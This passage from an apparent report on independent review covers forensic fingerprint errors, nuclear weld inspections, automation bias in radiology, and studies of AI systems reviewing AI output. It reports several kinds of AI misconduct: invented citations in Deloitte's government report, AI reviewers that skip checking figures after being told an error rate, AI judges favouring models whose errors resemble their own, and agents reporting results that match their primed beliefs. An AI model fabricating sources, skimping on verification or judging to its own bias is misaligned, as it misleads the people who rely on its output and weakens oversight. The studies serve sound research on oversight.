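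A blind verifier might have avoided the error, but might also have been misled by the ten similar features. No FBI examiner assessed the same evidence without knowing the first result, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the similarity and the knowledge of the earlier result each contributed. The database search made a confusing candidate more likely, because it picks out the most similar prints even when the true source is not in the database.

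The inspector general made 18 recommendations and later reviewed the FBI's progress on them in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). By then, FBI examiners had to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any known print, which made it harder to read features into the crime-scene print afterwards. The laboratory had also introduced blind verification for the cases with the greatest risk of error, such as those that depend on a single print. In ordinary cases, verifiers still knew the first examiner's conclusion and which finger to look at.

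The FBI told the inspector general that it had issued no fingerprint report with a known error since the Mayfield case. This is only limited evidence of improvement, because the laboratory's own checks had not revealed the Mayfield error. That error was discovered because the Spanish police kept investigating.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the consulting firm Deloitte's review of a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book and attributed it to one of his colleagues. According to the Associated Press, Rudge found up to 20 errors, including references to nonexistent research and an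 invented quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte reviewed the report and confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. In October the department published a corrected version, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The new version included a disclosure, missing from the first, that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. AI is the likely source of the errors, because language models often invent references, but Deloitte did not publicly confirm this and did not answer when the Associated Press asked.

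Even less is known about the review layers. The corrected report does not state who checked the first version before delivery, whether they knew AI had helped write it, or whether anyone tried to find the cited works. The department also accepted and published the report without noticing the errors.

These gaps matter because the remedy depends on what failed. If Deloitte had assigned nobody to check the references, it needed to add a check, but if a reviewer had looked only at their format and whether they seemed plausible, Deloitte needed to change what the reviewer did. Rudge became suspicious because the supposed book was outside the colleague's field, but a reviewer without that knowledge could still have searched for it in a library catalogue. The public evidence shows that the errors escaped detection, but not which layer failed or whether there was a suitable layer.

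### What investigations can and cannot establish

Investigations can uncover causes of error that a test with known defects would probably miss. Such a test usually gives people new cases and the right equipment. It would not show analysts repeating an earlier wrong explanation for 11 years, or training on one type of crack drawing attention away from another.

Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues describe two more examples from nuclear plants. At the Ginna plant in New York, staff listed the wrong material for a weld, so the examiners correctly carried out the wrong procedure. Reviews by the contractor and the plant missed the mistake, and the NRC found it when reading the plant's paperwork. At North Anna in Virginia, examiners missed five large flaws in a weld. Later modelling showed that their probes sent sound into the metal at 30 degrees instead of the specified 40, which made flaws on the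 inside of the pipe harder to detect. A second examiner using the same probe would have helped little.

Such cases are limited as evidence because they all begin with a failure. Shearon Harris and Palisades both lacked independent review, but this does not show that its absence causes misses. If 90% of all inspections had no independent review and it made no difference to the results, two randomly chosen failures would both lack it 81% of the time. To show that independent review helps, investigators would also need to know how often successful inspections had it. The evidence that it helps comes mainly from experiments and from tests in which several people read the same material.

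The same problem affects an observation in the inspector general's report. A fingerprint expert who had spent 14 years on a certification board recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one of which involved candidates from computer searches. This fits the explanation that searches find misleadingly similar prints, but it does not show how much searches raise the risk of error, because the expert did not say how many correct identifications also came from them.

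Hindsight also makes these errors difficult to investigate, because once investigators know where the crack is, they can easily underestimate how ambiguous it looked before. A fairer test would mix the recording with others and give them to analysts who do not know that anyone missed a flaw. Investigators also have some freedom in deciding what counts as a cause. In *Harris Special Inspection Question & Answers* (2013), NRC told the public that the miss was ultimately "a failure on the part of the people performing the inspection". Its full report gave much more attention to the contract, the working conditions and the lack of required independence. Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues warn that reducing a chain of events to one human error encourages familiar remedies, such as more training and more procedures, which can create new weaknesses. The training before the Palisades inspection is an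 example.

Investigators can better estimate how often a review layer fails by rechecking everything it handled, not just the error it missed. AREVA and EPRI re-read all the 2012 data from Shearon Harris and found no other missed flaws. The original analysts had found four of the five nozzles known to be flawed, or 80%. With so few flaws, their true detection rate could have been between 28% and 99%, at 95% confidence. The 80% figure is also too high if the later readers missed any flaws that the original analysts had missed.

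## People checking automated results

A person who checks software's results can err by accepting wrong results or rejecting correct ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated results without enough checking, and disuse is the neglect or rejection of a reliable system.

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the software did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong report or instruction. Bertović summarises a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while people without the aid noticed 97%. In a 2004 study by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues, experienced mammogram readers used software that marks suspicious areas. When the software failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, they did worse than readers without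 the software.

Relying too little on software can be just as common as relying on it too much. In a 2000 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, 67 to 84% of participants relied too little on an aid for detecting military targets. People trust software less after many false alarms, or after an obvious mistake on an easy case. If an organisation sets a low threshold so that its software misses very little, reviewers may therefore dismiss real findings along with the false ones.

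### Trainee inspectors and a faulty aid

Bertović looked for both failures in one experiment. She gave 70 trainee inspectors seven images of a weld containing 36 indications, and a report that she said came from an automated aid. She had written the report herself and put seven errors in it: three missed indications, two wrong measurements and two false alarms. The trainees had to check whether the aid had found every indication and measured it correctly. Bertović excluded two trainees who had apparently misunderstood the task.

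On average the other 68 accepted 3.8 of the seven errors, and everyone accepted at least one. They were about as likely to accept a missed indication as a false alarm. Screen recordings of 44 participants showed that many skipped steps in the instructions. Only 57% zoomed in on every indication and 39% measured every one. People who zoomed in less often accepted more errors.

The same people also introduced errors into correct results. About 71% changed at least one of the aid's correct measurements, and 15% removed a correctly reported indication. The checkers raised the share of indications detected from 91% to 94%, but lowered the share measured correctly from 94% to 86%, more than doubling the rate of wrong measurements.

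Bertović doubts that distrust explains the changed measurements. The rule for measuring an indication was complicated, and some trainees may have applied it wrongly. The experiment also had no group that worked without the aid, so it cannot show how many of the seven errors the trainees accepted because of automation bias and how many they would have made anyway.

Half the trainees were told that the aid was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct, but this made no difference to how they rated it. The two descriptions were similar, and all the trainees could see the aid's errors. Trainees who spotted an error among the first seven indications accepted 2.9 of the seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who spotted their first one later. Seeing an early error may have made them more careful, but careful people are also more likely to spot an error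 early.

### Software and analysts reading the same tubes

Researchers used Argonne's steam generator mock-up to compare software directly with people. They ran a widely used commercial program on recordings from the fast probe that human teams had already analysed. The program first identifies which part of the steam generator each stretch of data comes from. It then selects signals above a set voltage and applies rules about their shape to classify them as flaws or non-flaws.

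At the support plates, the researchers tried two arrangements of these rules. With one set of rules for flaws, the program missed 23 flaws and made 49 false calls. With several overlapping sets, it missed 12 and made 93 false calls, some of which may have been duplicates. The overlapping sets added about four false calls for each additional flaw they found. Nearly all the additional flaws were in dented areas, where human analysts also had trouble.

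With several sets of rules, the program detected more cracks at the support plates than the human teams did, and with one set it detected fewer. These differences were small compared with those between human teams. The comparison also favoured the software, because the researchers had adjusted its rules on tubes from the same mock-up, whose flaws they knew, while the human teams had no chance to practise on such tubes.

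A person would easily have seen some of the flaws the program missed. It rejected one clear crack signal because the signal's phase, which its rules test, was outside the expected range. It also missed several large signals from intergranular attack (corrosion along the boundaries between the metal's grains), which does not produce a consistent pattern. Near the top of the tube sheet, the program made false calls in more than 30% of the sound sections.

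NRC also warns of errors that affect a whole stretch of tube. If the program misidentifies a support plate, it applies the wrong rules to the data around that plate. If its settings leave a gap between two neighbouring regions, it never examines the gap. In both cases the output may list no flaws, just as it would for a sound tube.

EPRI's guidelines recommend that at least one human team review the software's signal classifications, but that review covers only the signals the software reported. A person who reads the recordings without seeing the software's results could also catch a clear signal that does not fit the software's rules, and the software could catch a faint one that a tired analyst passes over. Argonne's detection rates do not show how often one would catch what the other missed, because they do not show how many flaws both missed.

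### When an AI reads the mammogram first

Breast screening provides the best evidence on how experts treat automated results. Many European programmes already have two people read each mammogram, so researchers can replace one of them with an AI and compare the results.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used the mammograms of 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each made first readings. Four other radiologists then read every case once. They saw the first reader's findings as plain boxes on the image and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The second reader's decision was final.

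For each case, the researchers chose at random whether the second reader saw boxes from the AI or from a radiologist, and whether the reader was told the source. They had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI first, then a radiologist | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
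| Radiologist alone, average | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist first, then another radiologist | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The study's abstract mistakenly presents the second row's figures as the AI's own performance. This error makes the AI look considerably more accurate than it was and hides how much the second readers improved on its results.

Final accuracy was lower with the AI first because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers removed only some of them. But when Sossavi and colleagues accounted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that reading. Most of this advantage came from second readers rejecting the AI's false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues think this suggests that radiologists examine an AI's opinion more critically than a colleague's.

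Another explanation is that the AI's mistakes were easier to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of the boxes the AI drew around large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those around harmless lumps. The researchers randomised who read first but could not randomise what kinds of mistake each reader made. A fairer test would show second readers the same wrong box and vary only whether they believed it came from an AI.

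The experiment includes a fair test of disclosure, in which telling second readers who had made the first reading raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 40%. Sossavi and colleagues report that second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not, but these rates do not match the study's own counts. Across both conditions, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms and 20 of 52 missed cancers, or 48% of all errors. The low share of missed cancers corrected suggests high dependence between the readers. The published test statistic fits 84 and 60 corrections in two groups of 440 readings, so the percentages probably refer to all readings, not just the wrong ones. Disclosure therefore likely helps, but how much it raises the share of errors corrected is unknown.

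Those counts are also questionable because they imply that first readers had an overall specificity of 72%, even though half of the first readings came from radiologists, who averaged 84.5%.

Second readers also made new errors. They raised 55 false alarms where the first reader had correctly found nothing, and they dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader, in each case the AI, had correctly marked. If each arm contained half of the cancer readings, these dismissals lowered sensitivity in the AI-first arm by about seven percentage points. Without them, sensitivity in that arm would have been about 92%, slightly higher than in the radiologist-first arm.

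Distrust of AI is unlikely to explain all 13 cases, because in six of them the second reader did not know that the AI had drawn the box. Most of these cancers were small or subtle, and the AI's frequent false alarms may have made its correct boxes less convincing. In some cases the AI had marked a real cancer in one breast and a harmless spot in the other.

An earlier experiment found strong automation bias among radiologists. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably built up trust. Sossavi's second readers had received a summary of the AI's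 typical failures before they started, and then saw many of those failures. Whether experts trust an AI too much or too little may depend largely on what they have seen it do.

Sossavi's figures do not predict what would happen in ordinary screening. Reweighted to a realistic cancer rate of 0.6%, they imply that readers would recall about 21% of women for further tests when the AI read first and 17% when a radiologist did, compared with about 4% in UK programmes. The second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and nobody reviewed their decisions.

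### Who can overrule the AI

Four larger studies published in 2026 used AI at different points in breast screening. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) reran past cases with an AI in place of the second human reader (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe the GEMINI study in Scotland, which used an AI as a safety net after the usual double reading (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). In Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Gommers and colleagues published the final results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

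| Study | Women | Role of the AI | Who could overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 45,602 | Second reader | Two human arbiters could overrule the AI or the first reader |
| de Vries and colleagues | 10,889 | Extra reader after double reading | Humans could dismiss the AI's flags, but the AI could not cancel a human recall |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 15,356 | Third reader | A consensus conference could dismiss a flag from the AI or either radiologist |
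| Gommers and colleagues | About 106,000 | Choosing one or two readers and marking suspicious areas | Radiologists decided whom to recall, but the AI's score decided whether a second one looked |

In the first three studies, an AI flag could lead to further tests only if people agreed with it. The exception was at one of Warren's two centres, in cases where the first reader had also flagged the woman. The benefit therefore depended on whether the people making the final decision could tell the AI's correct flags from its false ones.

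Warren and colleagues took mammograms from two London screening centres, kept the original first reader's decision, and used Google's AI as the second reader. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration, which were only the disagreements at one centre and every recall at the other. After arbitration, one human reader and the AI had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. The sensitivities look low because they are calculated from all cancers found over the next 39 months, including those found at the next screening round.

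Doctors later found 371 cancers that the original screening had missed or that had not yet been visible. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 124 of these, compared with 51 for the two human readers. After arbitration, only 31 and 21 remained flagged, respectively, so the arbiters had discarded most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

The arbiters also overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases (74%) where it wrongly flagged a healthy woman. But they overruled 93 flags on women who did have cancer, about one for every 25 false alarms they removed. The original screening had found only 13 of those 93 cancers.

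Many of these 93 decisions were more reasonable than they sound. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location in 84 of the cases, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who judged the tissue there harmless was right about that tissue. The AI had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24 cases. Studies that count any flag on a woman with cancer as a success will therefore overstate how much an AI could help a reader who checks the places it marked.

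Earlier mammograms may also have misled the arbiters. These images were available in 75% of the 93 cases, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. The AI did not use them, and the arbiters may have dismissed its flag because a spot had not changed. An unchanged spot is usually reassuring, but some cancers grow slowly.

Another Swedish study suggests that groups of radiologists need more convincing by an AI than by a colleague. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and a consensus discussion decided whom to recall. Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists recalled about 5% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Doctors found cancer in 22% of the recalled women in the AI group and 3% of those in the radiologist group. Recalling women more selectively would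 raise this percentage even if the flags were equally good, but doctors also found cancer in a larger share of all flagged women in the AI group (about 1.0%) than in the radiologist group (about 0.5%).

### What an additional AI reader finds and costs

In GEMINI, the human readers saw the AI's opinion only after they had finished their own double reading and any arbitration, which protected the routine readings from automation bias. The AI then flagged 1,345 women whom the humans had decided not to recall. After another look, human reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening.

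For four of the 11 cancers, arbitrators had already considered recalling the woman and decided against it. The AI's flag led reviewers to change that decision. A later review layer can therefore recover some correct findings that arbitration rejected, as long as it has the power to reopen the case.

Reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flagged cases and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. They recalled 17% when they took one to two minutes. People naturally spend longer on images that look suspicious, so this difference does not show that slower reviews would find more cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women who were not recalled had cancer, because de Vries and colleagues do not have the three-year follow-up.

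The German third-reader study found 115 cancers, ten of which only the AI had flagged. To find those ten, the consensus conference discussed 861 more cases and recalled 149 more women, or about 86 discussions and 15 recalls for each additional cancer. The nine invasive cancers among the ten were all of a relatively slow-growing type, so finding them early may matter less than one would expect from the number alone. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative cancers, which are an aggressive type.

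One radiologist and the AI together would have found about 110 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for the two radiologists. Lehnen and colleagues could not count cancers that the conference dismissed or that everyone missed, so the true detection rates are lower than these figures imply.

AI also changes where people spend their time. In Warren's study, it cut the number of human screen readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose mammograms the software could not process. But the share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, Warren and colleagues estimate overall savings of 36% and 44%. A centre short of senior readers may gain less, because they are often the ones who arbitrate.

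De Vries and colleagues simulated a way to offset the additional reviews. The AI would replace the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's decision not to recall a woman. Combined with the safety net, this would have cut human readings by up to 31% while still finding all 117 cancers. But the AI could then end a review early, whereas in the live study it could only extend one. The simulation also used first readings made by people who knew that a colleague would read every case too. They might work differently if they knew that software would often replace that colleague.

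Only the Swedish trial assigned women at random to screening with or without AI, so it provides the strongest evidence that such an arrangement can work. Gommers and colleagues report that radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which include many that the screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced reading workload by 44%.

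The trial does not show which part of the arrangement helped. Radiologists saw the AI's marks, which may have drawn their attention to cancers they would otherwise have missed. Second readers also saw only the mammograms that the AI's risk score rated most likely to show cancer, which should have weakened the low-prevalence effect in those readings. A programme that reduced readings without providing the marks, or used a less accurate AI, might not get the same result.

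### Reviewing text written by AI

An AI that reads mammograms draws a box around an area for its reviewer to examine, but a language model's false statements usually look just like its true ones. The language model's reviewer has to decide which statements to check, much like someone auditing a spreadsheet.

In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using drafts that the researchers described as AI-written. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and they sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The doctors were checking short texts in their own field and knew they were responsible for the replies.

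Drafts can also influence the answers of reviewers who do edit them. In a 2024 study by Shan Chen and colleagues, six cancer doctors answered patients' questions on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The edited answers were closer in content to the AI's drafts than to the answers the doctors wrote unaided. Some of this difference may have been an improvement, since the drafts often included useful advice that a busy doctor would leave out. But the doctors judged that about 7% of the drafts could have caused severe harm if sent unedited. A reviewer who starts from a draft may not think of things they would have included when writing unaided.

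Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare AI-written medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. About 1.5% of the sentences in the notes (roughly 190) contained something the transcript did not support, and about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts (roughly 1,700) contained relevant information that was missing from the notes. A doctor who was in the room may remember what is missing, but a colleague who reviews only the note has little chance of noticing the omission.

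Surveys suggest that many people don't check at all. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The same year, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues published a survey of 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. Some said they did not check because they lacked the time or did not know enough about the subject to judge the answer. People who lack time need fewer items to check, and people who lack knowledge need access to the sources or a reviewer who knows the field, so telling either group to review everything carefully would not help.

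## AI systems as reviewers

When people lack the time to check AI output, another AI system can do some of the checking. Companies already sell AI tools that review research papers and code. Researchers have tested AI reviewers much as they test human ones, mainly by planting errors.

### What AI reviewers catch

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. A first set of errors had proved too easy for AI, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text that readers need. The best of eleven systems, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93.

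Pooling helped because different systems found different errors, whereas running the same model again found nothing new. But the systems still missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed about one error in 6,500, but they all missed seven in 100. All seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't tell whether they tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems flagged it.

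Litvak did not measure false alarms. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates, and nobody knows how many were correct. Systems that made more comments also tended to catch more errors, so some may have caught more only because they had a lower threshold for commenting.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both the errors that AI reviewers caught and their false alarms. The researchers planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve systems. One was their own, Skepthical, which retrieves the cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and recomputes numbers. The table shows the share of errors in the astrophysics papers that each of six systems caught.

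| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, detailed prompt | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
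| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the errors and Gemini 12%. Two small models trained on past reviews or to detect errors in papers caught fewer than 3%. Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked, such as the ability to run a calculation. Skepthical did best on citations in astrophysics because it always reads the cited papers. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the other models seemed to have learned the literature already.

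Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on unaltered copies, and claims about mathematics were the main source of false alarms. But AI judges determined which planted errors a review had detected and assessed many of the possible false alarms. These judges came from the same three companies as most of the reviewers. A judge that made the same mistake as a reviewer could have accepted a false alarm as a real error.

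*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) is a study of errors in published AI papers. Its checker used GPT-5 twice, first to find mistakes and then to reject false alarms. People also checked for false alarms. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99% of 2,500 papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper.

The researchers examined 316 mistakes that the checker flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, so its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, was 83%. To estimate its recall, or sensitivity, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. The precision figure is therefore based on natural mistakes and the recall figure on planted ones. Automation bias may have slightly inflated the precision figure.

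These catch rates are well above the roughly 30% of major errors that human reviewers found in the medical journal tests, but the papers and errors were different. The rates also become outdated quickly because developers keep replacing the models.

### How far models share errors

An AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that did the work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested for shared mistakes using multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%.

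This measure differs from the conditional miss rate because it leaves out questions that only one model got wrong. It matters when a reviewer solves a problem again and compares answers, because two wrong answers reveal a problem if they differ but look like confirmation if they match. The 33% baseline is probably too low, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would agree more often than that.

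Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models shared more errors if they came from the same company or if both were accurate, even when the accurate models came from different companies. When some models graded others without an answer key, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, therefore compares their observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

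CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

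Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate model from another company as 67% correct. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes more like each other's. These findings are correlations, and the researchers tested only questions with fixed answers.

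Similar overlap appears between ordinary language models and more recent judges called "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two decision models. Both kinds judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria that people had already applied. The language models repeated 96% of the errors that one decision model, Jev, had made with the most confidence, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 87% and 48%.

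Some of these "errors" are debatable. Where several people had rated the same text, they had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The models may also have lacked rating conventions that the people knew. The overlap still limits a common way to save money, in which a cheap model decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a more expensive model. In the study, this often cut costs by more than half, but with the cheaper language models as the second stage, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The second model never sees the first model's confident mistakes, and would usually have repeated them if it had.

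A unanimous panel of AI judges is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the judges tend to make the same errors. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5, and that varying the company, the prompt or the training run did not remove the shared errors.

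### A second review by another model

Models may overlap less when searching a document for errors, which is a broader task than judging answers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. In a same-model review, Claude read the document in a new session, without the conversation that had produced it. In a cross-model review, a model from another company read it. A program then matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors.

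| Reviews | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|
| Claude once | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| GPT-5.4 once | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52%) |

After one Claude review, a second Claude review found 8 more errors, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more, a statistically significant difference. Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors. Together they found less than the 64% predicted by multiplying their miss rates, which assumes that their misses are independent. On THERP's scale, the dependence between the two models was between moderate and high, and the dependence between two Claude reviews was above high.

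The table also shows that a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews, so the mixed pair may have done better mainly because it included a stronger reviewer. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude, even though it came from another company. Song therefore concludes that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one.

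Song also warns that the same-model reviews exist only as summaries that an AI session wrote into files, with no original output to compare them with. Song excluded one set of reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The remaining same-model reviews matched 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds, and the headline comparison uses the best round. The matching program could count a comment as a match merely because it pointed to the right line, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It may also have undercounted Claude's matches, since many of Claude's reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

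An AI reviewer from another company can raise false alarms of its own. In 136 cases, these reviewers wrongly flagged a feature or tool mentioned in the document as nonexistent, perhaps because it was missing from their training data. People who resolve such disagreements need to look up the feature rather than rely on the model that sounds more certain.

People and AI systems may complement each other better than two AI systems do. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and a group of AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs of the same papers. But that could also be because the two groups care about different things, or because one raises more false alarms. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to count the real errors that each group found and the other missed.

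### How much an AI reviewer checks

People miss more defects when defects are rare, even if they keep looking, while an AI reviewer can choose to skip the check entirely. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 short financial briefs to review, each with nine figures from company filings. Some briefs contained one wrong figure, and the reviewer could look up the original figures one at a time. According to its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each escaped error wasted 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 ÷ 600).

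When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it nearly always checked all nine figures or none. At 2%, it checked none in about three-quarters of the briefs. At 5%, it checked all nine in about half of them, and at 10% and above it checked all nine in every brief.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 briefs, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the 40. It missed none when it had the true rate. Each time it missed an error, it did so because it had not looked up the figures that would have exposed it. Whenever it did look them up, it corrected the mistake.

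A warning did not solve the problem. Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the writer's track record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 briefs the reviewer noted that the 3% error rate was unverified and then checked nothing. Leaving out unmeasured error rates or making the lookups compulsory would be safer. The experiment used only one model, whose instructions stated the costs, so a reviewer without such instructions might behave differently.

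### Problems that auditors leave open

Finding a problem in review does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers. For each paper, agents rebuilt the data, tried to reproduce the main result and repeated the analysis with other defensible choices, typically in 192 combinations. A separate agent audited the code for these repeated analyses, and other agents fixed the errors it found.

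The first round of audits produced 67 critical and 371 serious findings. By the end, no critical findings remained, but 108 serious ones were still open in 69 papers. Gao and Xiao state that 14 can change estimates, though it is unclear whether they mean 14 findings or 14 papers. Their pipeline would not accept an analysis with an open critical finding, but it accepted analyses with open serious ones. Anyone using the results therefore needs the list of open findings as well as the audit result.

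These counts also leave out anything the auditors missed. No agent checked its own work, but all the agents ran on two models from the same company, so an auditor could have shared a misconception with the agent that wrote the code.

### Sound analyses with opposite conclusions

An analysis can be free of errors, pass review and still be misleading. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different prior beliefs. Some agents, for example, started out believing that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and others that it strengthens that support. None was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

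The agents tended to report what they had been told to believe, even when the researchers shuffled the immigration data so that it had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. Across four questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports (86%). Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, three experts to each, and a majority of the three passed 31 of them (78%). Reports from both sides passed about equally often.

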